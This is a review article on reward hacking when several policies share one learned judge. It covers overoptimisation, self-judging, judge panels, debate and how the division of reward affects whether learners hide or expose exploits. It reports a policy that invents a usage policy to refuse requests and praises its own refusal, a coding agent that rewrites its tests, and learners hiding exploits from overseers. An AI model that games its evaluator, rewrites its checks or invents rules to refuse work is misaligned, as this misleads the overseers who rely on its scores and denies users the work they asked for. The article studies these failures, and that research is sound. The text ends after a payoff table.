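# Reward model exploitation when several learning policies share one learned evaluator

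## One learned judge, several learners

Reward model exploitation happens when an AI system in training raises its score from a learned evaluator without getting better at its task. The evaluator stands in for human judgement and makes mistakes, and training reinforces whatever scores well, including output that the evaluator scores too highly. In the simplest case, one system trains against one evaluator, but several training methods use the same evaluator to score multiple systems or roles. Some of these methods make models compete or argue, and others periodically replace weak models with copies of strong ones. All the models or roles can then exploit the same error in the evaluator.

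### Policies, rewards and judges

A policy is the rule by which a system acts. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a mapping from everything the system has observed and done so far to a probability distribution over its next action. A language model's actions are words or pieces of words, and its weights, the numbers inside the network, determine how likely each one is. A reward is a number attached to what the policy did, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make high-reward behaviour more likely. A policy whose weights are being adjusted this way is a learner.

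Leike and colleagues point out that games have built-in rewards, such as the score in Atari games or a win in StarCraft II, but tasks like answering emails or running a business have nothing comparable, and their goals exist only in the user's intentions. They proposed learning the reward from human feedback and then training the policy on the learned reward.

The feedback is usually a comparison. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Engineers then fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number r, so that its numbers predict the picks. The standard recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, which Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, set out as follows:

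P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

When two responses have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will pick each one half the time. If response 1 scores one point higher, people should pick it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so a score of 12 has meaning only relative to other scores. For example, people should tend to prefer that response to one that scores 11.

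Baldo and colleagues trained one policy on a reward model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists and another on a reward model fitted to people's preferences between short stories. Each policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and its reward model scores them. Each response then gets an "advantage", which is its score minus the group's average. For example, if a group had only four responses, scoring 4, 3, 3 and 2, the update would make the first more likely and the last less likely.

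A language model can do the scoring instead. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, separates scalar reward models, which output only a number, from generative ones, which write a critique. A language model can also supply the comparisons that engineers use to fit a scalar model. Both uses require converting verdicts into rewards. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has the language model grade from 0 to 9 and takes the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

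*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, gives two practical reasons to use a learned judge. Nearly every task has some part that no program can check, such as whether code is maintainable, and a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, far more than people can read at training speed. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current models to supply the reward for future ones. "Judge" here means either a reward model that outputs a number or a language model that gives a verdict. A frozen judge's weights stay fixed while the learners train.

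### Why training reaches the judge's errors

A learned judge generalises from a limited set of examples. Human comparisons cover only the kinds of response that existed when the comparisons were collected. A policy in training drifts towards responses that nobody compared, and the judge has to extrapolate to score them. Language models that judge without a reference answer have a further weakness. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that such a judge can assess only how correct an answer looks, so it accepts plausible wrong answers. Judges with a reference answer can also fail. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested judges that compare a maths answer with the correct one, and one of them accepted a lone "{" as correct on 63% of problems.

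An error of this kind affects training only if the policy happens to produce the output that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions in a quantity called exposure, which multiplies the number of responses per training step, the rate at which the policy produces a pattern, and the judge's false-positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that it accepts). Their runs used 256 responses per step. A policy that wrote "{" in 1% of responses would collect 256 × 0.01 × 0.63, or about 1.6 undeserved rewards per step. One that wrote it once in ten thousand responses would take about 60 steps to collect a single reward. Each reward makes the policy more likely to produce the pattern again, which leads to more rewards. In all 12 main runs where an exploit took hold, the pattern with the highest starting exposure took hold first. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate did so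 in only six. The experimenters had planted the patterns by fine-tuning, because their untouched policy almost never produced them. Their result is therefore good evidence about which error a policy exploits first, but weaker evidence about how long an ordinary policy would take to reach any of them.

Ordinary policies do exploit learned reward models. In Baldo and colleagues' counselling runs, which trained on the reward model alone, the share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In creative writing, almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In both tasks, the reward model's score kept rising while the score on an outside benchmark fell.

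Brown-Cohen and Kenton go further and hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something else in the training prevents it. This happened in every single-policy run they tried. A better judge may not prevent it. One small policy that Liu and colleagues trained learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it and then praise its own refusal. These responses earned high marks from the judge it trained against and from two stronger language models, one that had supplied the gradings used to train that judge and one that had no part in the training. But the hypothesis may be too broad, since the strictest judge tested by Lyu and colleagues accepted none of their 14 test strings on more than 0.4% of problems, and no exploit took hold against it in 300 steps. Every learned judge probably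 has errors, but a given run may not be long or varied enough to reach them.

### Four ways to train against one judge

In self-play, a model trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, train one language model in two roles, a Challenger that writes instructions and a Solver that answers them. A reward model scores each answer given its instruction. The Solver's reward is that score, and the Challenger's is the negative of the average score on its instruction, so the Challenger gains by writing instructions that the Solver handles badly. If the Solver averages 6 on one instruction and 2 on another, the Challenger's update favours the second. Both roles' updates change the same weights, while the reward model's weights stay fixed. In some runs the game degenerated. With one reward model, the Solver began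 answering most instructions in Python, whether or not code was useful. To fix this, Kuba and colleagues added a second score, for quality, from a frozen copy of the starting model to both roles' rewards.

"Self-play" is also used more loosely. In Zhou's experiments, it means that one model, with no opponent, answers questions, judges its own answers and trains to prefer those it accepted. If the judge is the current policy, its standards can shift with every update. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) avoids this in its self-judging baseline by using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. Some two-role schemes use two sets of weights. *SPADE* (2026) describes an earlier system, R-Zero, whose Challenger and Solver start as copies of one model and then train separately. R-Zero therefore has two learners, whereas Kuba and colleagues use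 one.

In league training, policies train against a pool of opponents. The best-known case is AlphaStar, the StarCraft II system that Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Twelve learners trained for 44 days. Three were main agents, which the team wanted to be strong against everyone. Three "main exploiters" played only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses, and six "league exploiters" looked for strategies that would beat the entire pool. Each learner regularly added a frozen copy of itself to the pool, which grew to almost 900 players. The reward was the result of the match (+1, 0 or −1) plus some programmed bonuses for following human strategies, so AlphaStar had no learned judge to exploit. The poker system in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) has none either. It trains against a rated league, its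 own past checkpoints and some deliberately flawed players. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to a league with a learned judge, because it uses populations of attacking and defending language models and scores their conversations with a learned toxicity model.

Debate adds an argument before the judge's verdict. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which one policy plays two roles, Alice and Bob, and learns from both. Alice solves a maths problem and Bob criticises her solution. The judge, a smaller and weaker language model that stays frozen, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, but not either role's private reasoning, and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. The experimenters sample eight verdicts. Alice's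 reward, r, is the fraction in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r, so if six verdicts favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. This makes the reward constant-sum, meaning that either side's gain is exactly the other's loss, though there are separate penalties for bad formatting and over-long critiques. Only Alice's first answer is used at deployment, so Bob's sole purpose is to make the training signal more accurate. Whether he does so has to be tested by experiment, because he too is rewarded for persuading the judge.

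In population-based fine-tuning, the learners need not interact. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, train eight copies of a language model in parallel, each with slightly different settings, such as the learning rate, and periodically compare them on a validation test. A copy in the bottom quarter that trails the best by a moderate margin gets its settings altered. One that trails by a large margin gets the weights of a stronger copy, a mixture of both copies' settings and a further random change. Each copy earns reward only for its own answers, so one copy's improvement does not lower another's reward, though it can lead to a weaker copy being replaced. Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026), in *PopuLoRA*, combine population-based training with self-play. Four "teachers" write programming problems and four "students" solve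 them. A teacher earns more the more often its student fails, but nothing if the student always fails. Every ten steps, offspring of the strongest models in each group replace the weakest quarter. Both systems take their rewards from programmed checks, so they show how selection works but not what it does when a learned judge picks the survivors.

### What learners can share besides the judge

Suppose three models write summaries of news articles, and one frozen reward model scores them. The people whose comparisons trained the reward model tended to pick the more confident of two summaries, so it gives a carefully hedged summary 2 points and a confidently worded one 3, regardless of accuracy. Model A now uses confident wording in 60% of its summaries, model B in 10% and model C in 5%.

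If the policies share nothing but the judge, B and C can get worse only by finding the exploit themselves, which they may well do. Liu and colleagues trained three different base models separately on the same set of judges, and all three ended up exploiting every judge that graded without reasoning first. So when several models exploit the same judge, that doesn't prove that anything passed between them.

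If A, B and C are instead three prompts to a single network, they share weights, so the update that rewards A's confident summary also changes the network that B and C run on. Alice and Bob share weights in this way, as do Kuba and colleagues' two roles. The members of Castanyer and colleagues' population also share weights, but those weights are frozen. Each member trains only its own small add-on, so what it learns does not affect the others through the shared weights.

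The habit can also spread more slowly, through training data. Suppose the developers collect 100 summaries from each model, keep those that score 3 and fine-tune all three models on them. Seventy-five summaries pass, 60 of them from A, and all 75 are confidently worded. Fine-tuning on these summaries trains B and C to copy A's habit as if it were good writing.

Letting B see A's work can spread an exploit or expose it, depending on what B is rewarded for. If B reads A's summary before writing its own, B can copy the confident tone with no change to its weights. But if B's job is to criticise, the same access lets B point out to the judge that A's confident claim appears nowhere in the article.

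The last step is selection, and its effect depends on the measure used to select. The average scores are 2.6 for A, 2.1 for B and 2.05 for C. If the developers overwrite the lowest scorer with the highest, C becomes a copy of A, and the share of confident summaries across the group rises from 25% to 43% even though no model has learned anything new. Suppose the developers instead select by a trusted check, a measure of real accuracy that is not part of the reward. If C is the most accurate and A the least, A becomes a copy of C, and the share falls to about 7%.

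### Programmed graders, true outcomes and repeated samples

Some automatic rewards come from programmed graders, such as test suites and answer checkers, which apply rules that somebody wrote down. A learned judge applies whatever it absorbed from examples. The term "reward model" can cover both, and Wu's taxonomy defines it broadly enough to include hand-written rules and compilers. Learners exploit programmed graders too, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example of a coding agent that rewrites the tests it is supposed to pass. But the flaw there is a gap in code or access rights, which an engineer can find and close. When a learned judge accepts "{", there is no line of code behind the error to correct. Because the two fail differently, developers sometimes use one to compensate for the other's weaknesses. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to predict how software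 environments respond, reports that self-praise in the output misled its language-model judge, and it takes a fraction of the reward from a rule-based verifier that praise cannot affect.

In StarCraft, by contrast, winning is the designers' actual goal, not a proxy for it. When one of AlphaStar's exploiters beat a main agent with an odd strategy, it had therefore found a real weakness in its opponent. Games provide evidence about how competition uncovers weaknesses and how a pool of players keeps a record of them. They provide little evidence about learned judges, because the game's rules determine who wins and a player cannot change the result by persuasion.

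Each separately updated set of weights counts as one learner. Baldo and colleagues train one learner, because all 512 responses drawn per step come from one policy and update the same weights. This holds even though the responses in each group compete, since each one's advantage depends on the others' scores. Kenton and colleagues' debate also has one learner, which plays two roles, while Xu and colleagues' population has eight. A lucky sample in the debate changes how the model plays both roles, while a lucky sample in the population changes only one model until the next selection step.

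Sharing a judge raises three questions. The first is whether several learners, or learners competing with each other, find the judge's errors sooner than a single learner would with the same amount of training. The second is whether an exploit found by one learner spreads to the others, and how. The third is whether competition exposes exploits, because an opponent gains by pointing them out, or leaves every learner using the same error and none in a position to object.

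## What counts as exploiting a judge, and how it is measured

A learner exploits its judge when the judge's score rises over a stretch of training while true quality stays flat or falls. The score alone can't show this, because it also rises when the learner improves. Measuring exploitation therefore requires a second, trusted check, and somebody has to decide what that check should measure. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that if the aim is sound reasoning, accepting a right answer reached through wrong steps is an error.

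### Improvement, noise and bias

Suppose a learner answers 40 of 100 maths problems correctly, and training raises that to 60. If the judge accepts about 20 more answers than before, the learner's higher score reflects a real improvement.

Judges also make errors at random. Suppose a judge accepts a random 20% of wrong answers and rejects a random 10% of right ones. Right answers then get an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2, a difference of 0.7 instead of the 1 a perfect judge would give. This difference, which equals 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, determines the direction of learning. When it is positive, accuracy improves, though more slowly than with a perfect judge. When it is zero, there is nothing to learn from, and when it is negative, wrong answers get more reward on average than right ones. Learners can tolerate a lot of this noise. In one experiment that Gupta and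 Joshi describe, a model trained with rewards flipped on 40% of questions scored 72% on a maths benchmark, compared with 76% without noise.

A fixed bias matters even less. If a reward model scores every response two points too high, subtracting the group's average removes the error. A bias that varies between tasks can also be hard for the learner to exploit. A programming task with too few tests lets many wrong programs pass, but the learner doesn't choose its tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied unit tests with such gaps. Gupta and Joshi report that the gaps added 8.37 points to the training reward but changed accuracy on held-out tests by only 0.20. They also report that undeserved passes were present from the start and did not become more common over 800 training steps.

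An error becomes exploitable when it depends on something the learner can put into its response. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to an exact checker for arithmetic problems. When they flipped rewards at random, training took longer but reached about the same accuracy. They also tested a checker that accepted any response containing a chosen word. Accuracy was 86% with the unaltered checker, but it stalled at 64% when the word was "Certainly" and fell below 1% when it was "python". A model that opened with "Certainly!" usually went on to work through the problem properly, whereas the "python" model wrote code that it could not run and made up the result.

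Egashira and colleagues predict which patterns do harm by averaging the advantage that the true check would give to all responses containing a pattern. If a pattern is common at the start and tends to come with worse answers, rewarding it ruins the model. If it tends to come with better answers, accuracy rises but levels off below what it could have reached. The checker's overall error rate was a poor predictor of harm. A checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right number did less damage than one that accepted them on only one side, although the one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start.

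A model can develop an odd habit without exploiting the checker. When the checker rejected every response in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy kept improving. All of these errors were planted in a programmed checker, so the experiments show how an exploitable error affects training, but not how often learned judges have one.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares two rewards, here the judge's score and true quality. Write J₁(π) for the average score that policy π earns and J₂(π) for its average true quality. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

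J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that switching from π to π′ raises the score and lowers the quality.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the score counts only the attic, the score and the owner's values form a hackable pair, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the score counts the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms produces such a reversal.

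The reversal returns if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the kitchen every day and has a 90% chance each day of also cleaning the bedroom. It scores 0.9 a day on average and is worth 1.9 to the owner. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1, so the less useful robot scores higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can act at random, as language models do, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it does each thing. Apart from those two exceptions, the weights differ enough that some shift in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other.

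Almost any learned judge is therefore hackable before anyone trains against it. The definition establishes that a worse policy with a higher score exists, but not that training will find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test based on the result of training, in which reward hacking has occurred if the trained policy has lower true reward than the policy it started from. The "python" run counts as reward hacking under this test. The "Certainly" run does not, because its models began at about 20% accuracy and ended far above that. The test suits a developer who wants to know whether training did harm, but it misses a learner that improves for a while and then stalls because wrong answers now earn full marks.

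### When acceptance and hacking rise together

Score and quality often rise together at first, so exploitation can begin while accuracy is still improving. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) track the accepted share p, which is the fraction of outputs the judge accepts, and the hacked share q, which is the fraction of accepted outputs that are wrong. They assume the judge never rejects a correct output, so the fraction of outputs that are correct is p(1 − q).

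Suppose the judge accepts 60 of 100 outputs and 18 of those are wrong. The hacked share is 30%, and 42 outputs are correct. After some training it accepts 70. If 25 of them are wrong, both shares have risen, and so has the number of correct outputs, to 45. If 35 are wrong, only 35 are correct and the learner has become worse. The dividing line is 28 wrong outputs, a hacked share of 40%. In continuous form, correctness falls when

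p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as hacks make up a larger share of accepted outputs, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance.

Moya and colleagues also work out when the hacked share grows at all. Sort outputs into correct ones (G), hacks (H) and rejected ones (N), and let s with the matching subscript be the average direction in which the weights must move to make that group more likely. If the learner follows the exact gradient of the judge's reward, the accepted share and the hacked share rise together when

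(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive when the trait that distinguishes correct outputs from rejected ones is even stronger in hacks. For instance, accurate news summaries might sound more confident than rejected ones, and fabricated summaries more confident still. A step towards confidence then helps the fabrications most. The second term is never negative, and if the directions stay the same, it grows with the hacked share, because hacks make up more of what the learner is rewarded for. Hacking can therefore lead to more hacking, though the directions change as the weights do and the growth may stop.

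In the simulations, the outcome depended on the initial hacked share. At 10%, score and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. A small language model was also trained to replace digits in a sequence, using a programmed checker that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a wrong answer whose last two digits were right, and earlier fine-tuning had taught the model to copy that answer some of the time. After 20 rounds, the checker accepted 99.4% of outputs, but only 2.2% were correct.

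The training record alone cannot show whether the answers a judge accepts are right. Two worlds could have the same judge and the same verdicts, with every accepted answer right in one world and some wrong in the other. The learner would receive identical rewards in both, so the records would have the same statistics. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor restricted to the record can tell the two worlds apart. A person who reads the outputs may notice the wrong answers quickly, because they have outside knowledge of what a right answer looks like.

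### The overoptimisation curves

The best-known measurements of this pattern come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

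The gold score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. The gold score depends on d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a policy's distribution of responses has moved from its starting point. It follows d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 5 and returns to its starting level at d = 10.

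The simplest kind of random noise in the small reward model would not explain the fall in the gold score. If the model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, picking responses that score one point higher would raise the gold score by half a point on average. Noise with a different distribution could in principle cause a fall, but Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. They treated the gap between the two scores as a sign of exploitation and found it almost the same for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

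*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result, finding that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a policy can safely move given the amount of preference data. In their theory, the safe KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data adds about 0.7. Using 600 to 300,000 comparisons, they tested a related prediction, that the largest achievable gain in gold score grows with the square root of that logarithm. The prediction fit well, although they selected among sampled responses instead of training a policy.

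These studies all estimate true quality with another model, which limits them as evidence. Gao's and Aouad's gold scores come from another learned model, and the 2024 study used GPT-4's preferences. If that model shares an error with the judge under test, the comparison won't reveal the error. A trusted check is more convincing when it works differently from the judge, for example by comparing a final number with a known answer.

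### The judge–truth gap

For tasks with right and wrong answers, the natural measure is the share of outputs that the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Zhou calls accuracy EM, for "exact match", and splits the accepted share into two parts. The judge accepts correct answers except for the fraction it wrongly rejects, the false-negative rate (FNR). It also accepts a fraction of the wrong answers, the false-positive rate (FPR). Therefore

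accepted share = EM × (1 − FNR) + (1 − EM) × FPR

and subtracting EM from both sides gives

gap = (1 − EM) × FPR − EM × FNR

Suppose 20 of 100 answers are correct. If the judge rejects 10% of the correct answers and accepts 65% of the wrong ones, it accepts 18 + 52 = 70 answers, so the gap between its acceptance rate and the true accuracy is 50 points. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing and the false-positive rate rises to 90%, the judge accepts 18 + 72 = 90 answers, and the gap grows to 70 points with no change in accuracy. The gap is negative when the judge wrongly rejects more answers than it wrongly accepts.

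Since the false-positive rate can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − EM. A learner that is right 90% of the time can have a gap of at most 10 points, and one that is right 20% of the time can have a gap of up to 80. If accuracy is measured at the same time as the gap, this bound is true by arithmetic, because no judge can accept more than 100% of answers. Zhou presents the bound as falsifiable, which it is when Zhou uses accuracy from before training, because training can lower accuracy. The "python" models of Egashira and colleagues started at about 20% accuracy and ended near zero, so a checker that accepted nearly everything would have produced a gap of almost 100 points, well over the 80-point limit based on their starting accuracy.

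A large gap doesn't prove exploitation either, because a lenient judge has one before training starts, as the leaky unit tests did. Growth in the gap is evidence of exploitation, and that evidence is strongest if a frozen judge's false-positive rate also rises. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates on the learner's own outputs at the start and end of training, since a judge's record on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how it will handle later answers.

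### A model that grades its own answers

Zhou used the gap to audit a model that trains on its own verdicts. In each of two rounds, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, graded them without seeing the correct answers, and trained to prefer those it had accepted. The trusted check compared final answers with the published ones and played no part in training.

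On the 1,319 test problems, the accepted share rose from 0.716 to 0.938, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The gap between them grew from 0.51 to 0.74, and only this increase of 0.23 measures exploitation. About two-thirds of the final gap existed before training, because the untrained model accepted 65% of its own wrong answers.

Because the same model produced and graded the answers, its grading might have become more lenient as its weights changed. To rule this out, Zhou had the original model grade wrong answers from before and after training, on a subset of 128 problems. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training had a clean layout and faulty arithmetic, and were shorter on average than those it accepted before.

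Zhou ran a control to test whether the judge's verdicts caused the inflation. It used the same data and training method, but preferred answers were chosen by exact match. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and the gap between accuracy and the share of answers the judge accepted changed by less than 0.01. When preferred answers were chosen by the judge's verdicts, the accepted share rose by 0.14 and accuracy stayed flat. This is good evidence that the inflation came from the reward, not the training method.

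The effect appeared in three of five runs with Gemma-3-12B as both learner and judge. In those three, the accepted share rose by 0.16 to 0.21 while accuracy stayed the same. The judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82, and many more answers reached the length limit. The other two runs differed only in random seed and showed no inflation, so a single run without inflation is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

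Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the Qwen models answer in a fixed format without working through the problem, which left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. When the models could reason first, they got 76% to 88% right before training, and the gap after training was only 0.09 to 0.13. The 0.74 figure shows what can happen when a task is near the limit of a model's ability, but it is weak evidence about tasks the model can do easily.

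Selection can widen the gap without any training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, then kept the one that the same model, acting as judge, rated highest. This increased the gap from 0.20 for a single program to 0.59, but raised the share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests only from 0.27 to 0.29.

### Other judges and panels

An exploit could work on only one judge, in which case a second judge would catch it. Zhou had other models grade the 4-billion-parameter model's answers from before and after training. The table gives the share of wrong answers each judge accepted and the judge's "lead", which is the share of right answers it accepted minus the share of wrong ones. The figures come from the run with the mildest effect.

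| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Lead, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the learner itself) | 65% → 91% | 31 → 6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 36 → 10 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 38 → 17 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 21 → 5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 27 → 8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all three accepting | 44% → 55% | 31 → 9 points |

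The other judges played no part in the training, yet all of them became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The Llama judge is a partial exception. Its acceptance rate for wrong answers rose by only 9 points, and about half of the reduction in the gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers came from rejecting more right ones.

The last row shows a panel that accepts an answer only if judges from all three families accept it. It still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, barely fewer than the Llama judge alone. Averaged over three runs, the figure was 65%. Training directly against the panel raised its acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. Acceptance of wrong answers by a 14-billion-parameter judge outside the panel also rose, from 56% to 85%.

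Zhou explains this with a model in which each judge's chance of accepting a wrong answer depends on how plausible the answer looks. Suppose half of a learner's wrong answers are crude and half are polished, and each of three judges accepts 20% of the crude ones and 90% of the polished ones. Each judge then accepts 55% of wrong answers overall. If their errors were unrelated, all three would accept a wrong answer 0.55³, or about 17%, of the time. But all three accept 0.8% of the crude answers and 73% of the polished ones, which averages 37%. If training makes every wrong answer polished, all three accept 73%.

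Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. Majority voting, unanimity and weighted voting are all monotone, meaning that an extra vote to accept can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. As wrong answers become more plausible, every judge becomes more likely to accept them, and so does any monotone combination of judges. Where each judge is almost certain to accept, the panel is too. The proof assumes that the judges have only plausibility in common and that more of it always makes them more likely to accept. It doesn't cover a judge that runs a calculation, which can reject a plausible answer. Larger panels can also help where individual judges are less certain to accept. If nine judges each independently accept 90% of polished answers, all nine will accept only 39% of them.

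Real judges' errors are far from independent, even on material that nobody has optimised against them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another and scored them against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten openly available judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones and reports that varying the model family, the prompt or the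 training seed doesn't eliminate the shared errors.

### Making the judge answer first

In Zhou's experiments, the remedy that worked was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the learner's, and accept only a match. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers. Telling it to recompute the answer and reject if uncertain did little, and it still accepted 71.9%. The judge could see the learner's answer in both cases. Zhou concludes that a judge that reads an answer before committing to its own becomes anchored to it.

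Committing first also limits how often the judge accepts wrong answers, because it must independently make the same mistake to accept one. That can't happen more often than the judge makes mistakes. The 4-billion-parameter judge solved 93% of the problems, so its false-positive rate should be at most 7%. In a stricter version, the judge never saw the learner's answer. When used as the training reward, this version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, but the learner's accuracy at maths stayed flat.

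Solving each problem before grading the answers helped a judge that was much better at the problems than the learner. The judge solved 93% of them, while the learner, which had the same starting weights but no room to reason, solved about 21%. Developers who want to supervise a model stronger than the judge, as in the debates of Kenton and colleagues, don't have that advantage. In the Gemma runs, the judge that solved problems first could also reason at length, with a limit of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 256 for the ordinary judge, so some of the improvement there may come from the extra reasoning rather than from solving the problem first.

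Committing first can make a weak judge worse. On the coding problems, it cut the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs answers that can be matched, such as the final number in an arithmetic problem. Two good short stories may have nothing to match, and Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work. Retraining the judge on the errors that learners find is a separate remedy with its own difficulties.

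### From one learner to several

The exploit doesn't require a learner to judge itself, as Zhou's single learner usually did. A Qwen learner trained against a separate Llama judge still ended with a gap of 0.40. The wrong answers also fooled judges that had no part in producing them. If a second learner came to write the same kind of answer, a shared judge would probably reward it too, and switching to a judge from another model family would offer limited protection.

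The experiments don't show whether a second learner would start exploiting the judge sooner than the first, or whether it could learn to do so from the first. They also didn't reward any learner for pointing out a mistake. The five Gemma runs come closest to a group of learners, but they trained separately and had no contact.

With several learners, the gap has to be measured for each one. Suppose three learners each start with a gap of 10 points, and one finds an exploit that raises its gap to 40. The group average rises only to 20, which could be mistaken for slight leniency in the judge. The average reward can be even less informative. In a constant-sum game where two learners split one point per round, it is always half a point, whether they are becoming more accurate or more deceptive. An exploit then shows up in the trusted check and in which learner wins.

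## How the division of reward decides who gains from an exploit

When several learners share a judge, developers can reward each learner with its own score, make two learners compete for a fixed amount of reward, or give a whole team the same score. This choice determines whether a learner gains by using an exploit, hiding it or exposing it, even if the learner doesn't intend to do any of these.

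### Separate, constant-sum and shared rewards

Suppose learners A and B summarise news articles for the same judge. The judge gives 1 point for an accurate summary and 2 points for a confident but invented one.

If each learner receives its own score, A can raise its reward from 1 to 2 by exploiting the judge without affecting B's reward. A has no reason to hide the exploit from B, because it loses nothing if B uses it too. B gains nothing by exposing A, and both learners lose a source of reward if the developers then correct the judge. Selection can change these incentives. In Xu and colleagues' population, a copy that falls far enough behind has its weights replaced by a stronger copy's, so an exploit protects a copy only while its competitors lack it.

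With a constant-sum reward, anything A gains, B loses. The exploit helps A most while B lacks it, so A gains by hiding it. B gains by exposing it, provided that B can recognise the exploit and the judge acts on the objection. B has less incentive to expose the exploit if B also uses it, because a judge alerted to it may mark both down.

If policies A and B share one score, A's exploit also raises B's reward. B then gains by using the exploit or leaving it unreported, and loses by exposing it. The policies gain from hiding the exploit only from people who might correct the evaluator.

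### A contest between two learners

A small model shows what a constant-sum reward does when neither learner can object to the other's work. Each learner has one unit of effort to divide between honest work and the exploit. Putting all of it into honest work gives a score of 1 and a true quality of 1. Putting all of it into the exploit gives a score of 2 and a true quality of 0. The chance that A wins follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with the two learners' scores as r₁ and r₂, which gives these results:

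| | B works honestly | B exploits |
|---|---|---|
| A works honestly | A wins 50%; true quality 1 and 1 | A wins 27%; true quality 1 and 0 |
| A exploits | A wins 73%; true quality 0 and 1 | A wins 50%; true quality 0 and 0 |

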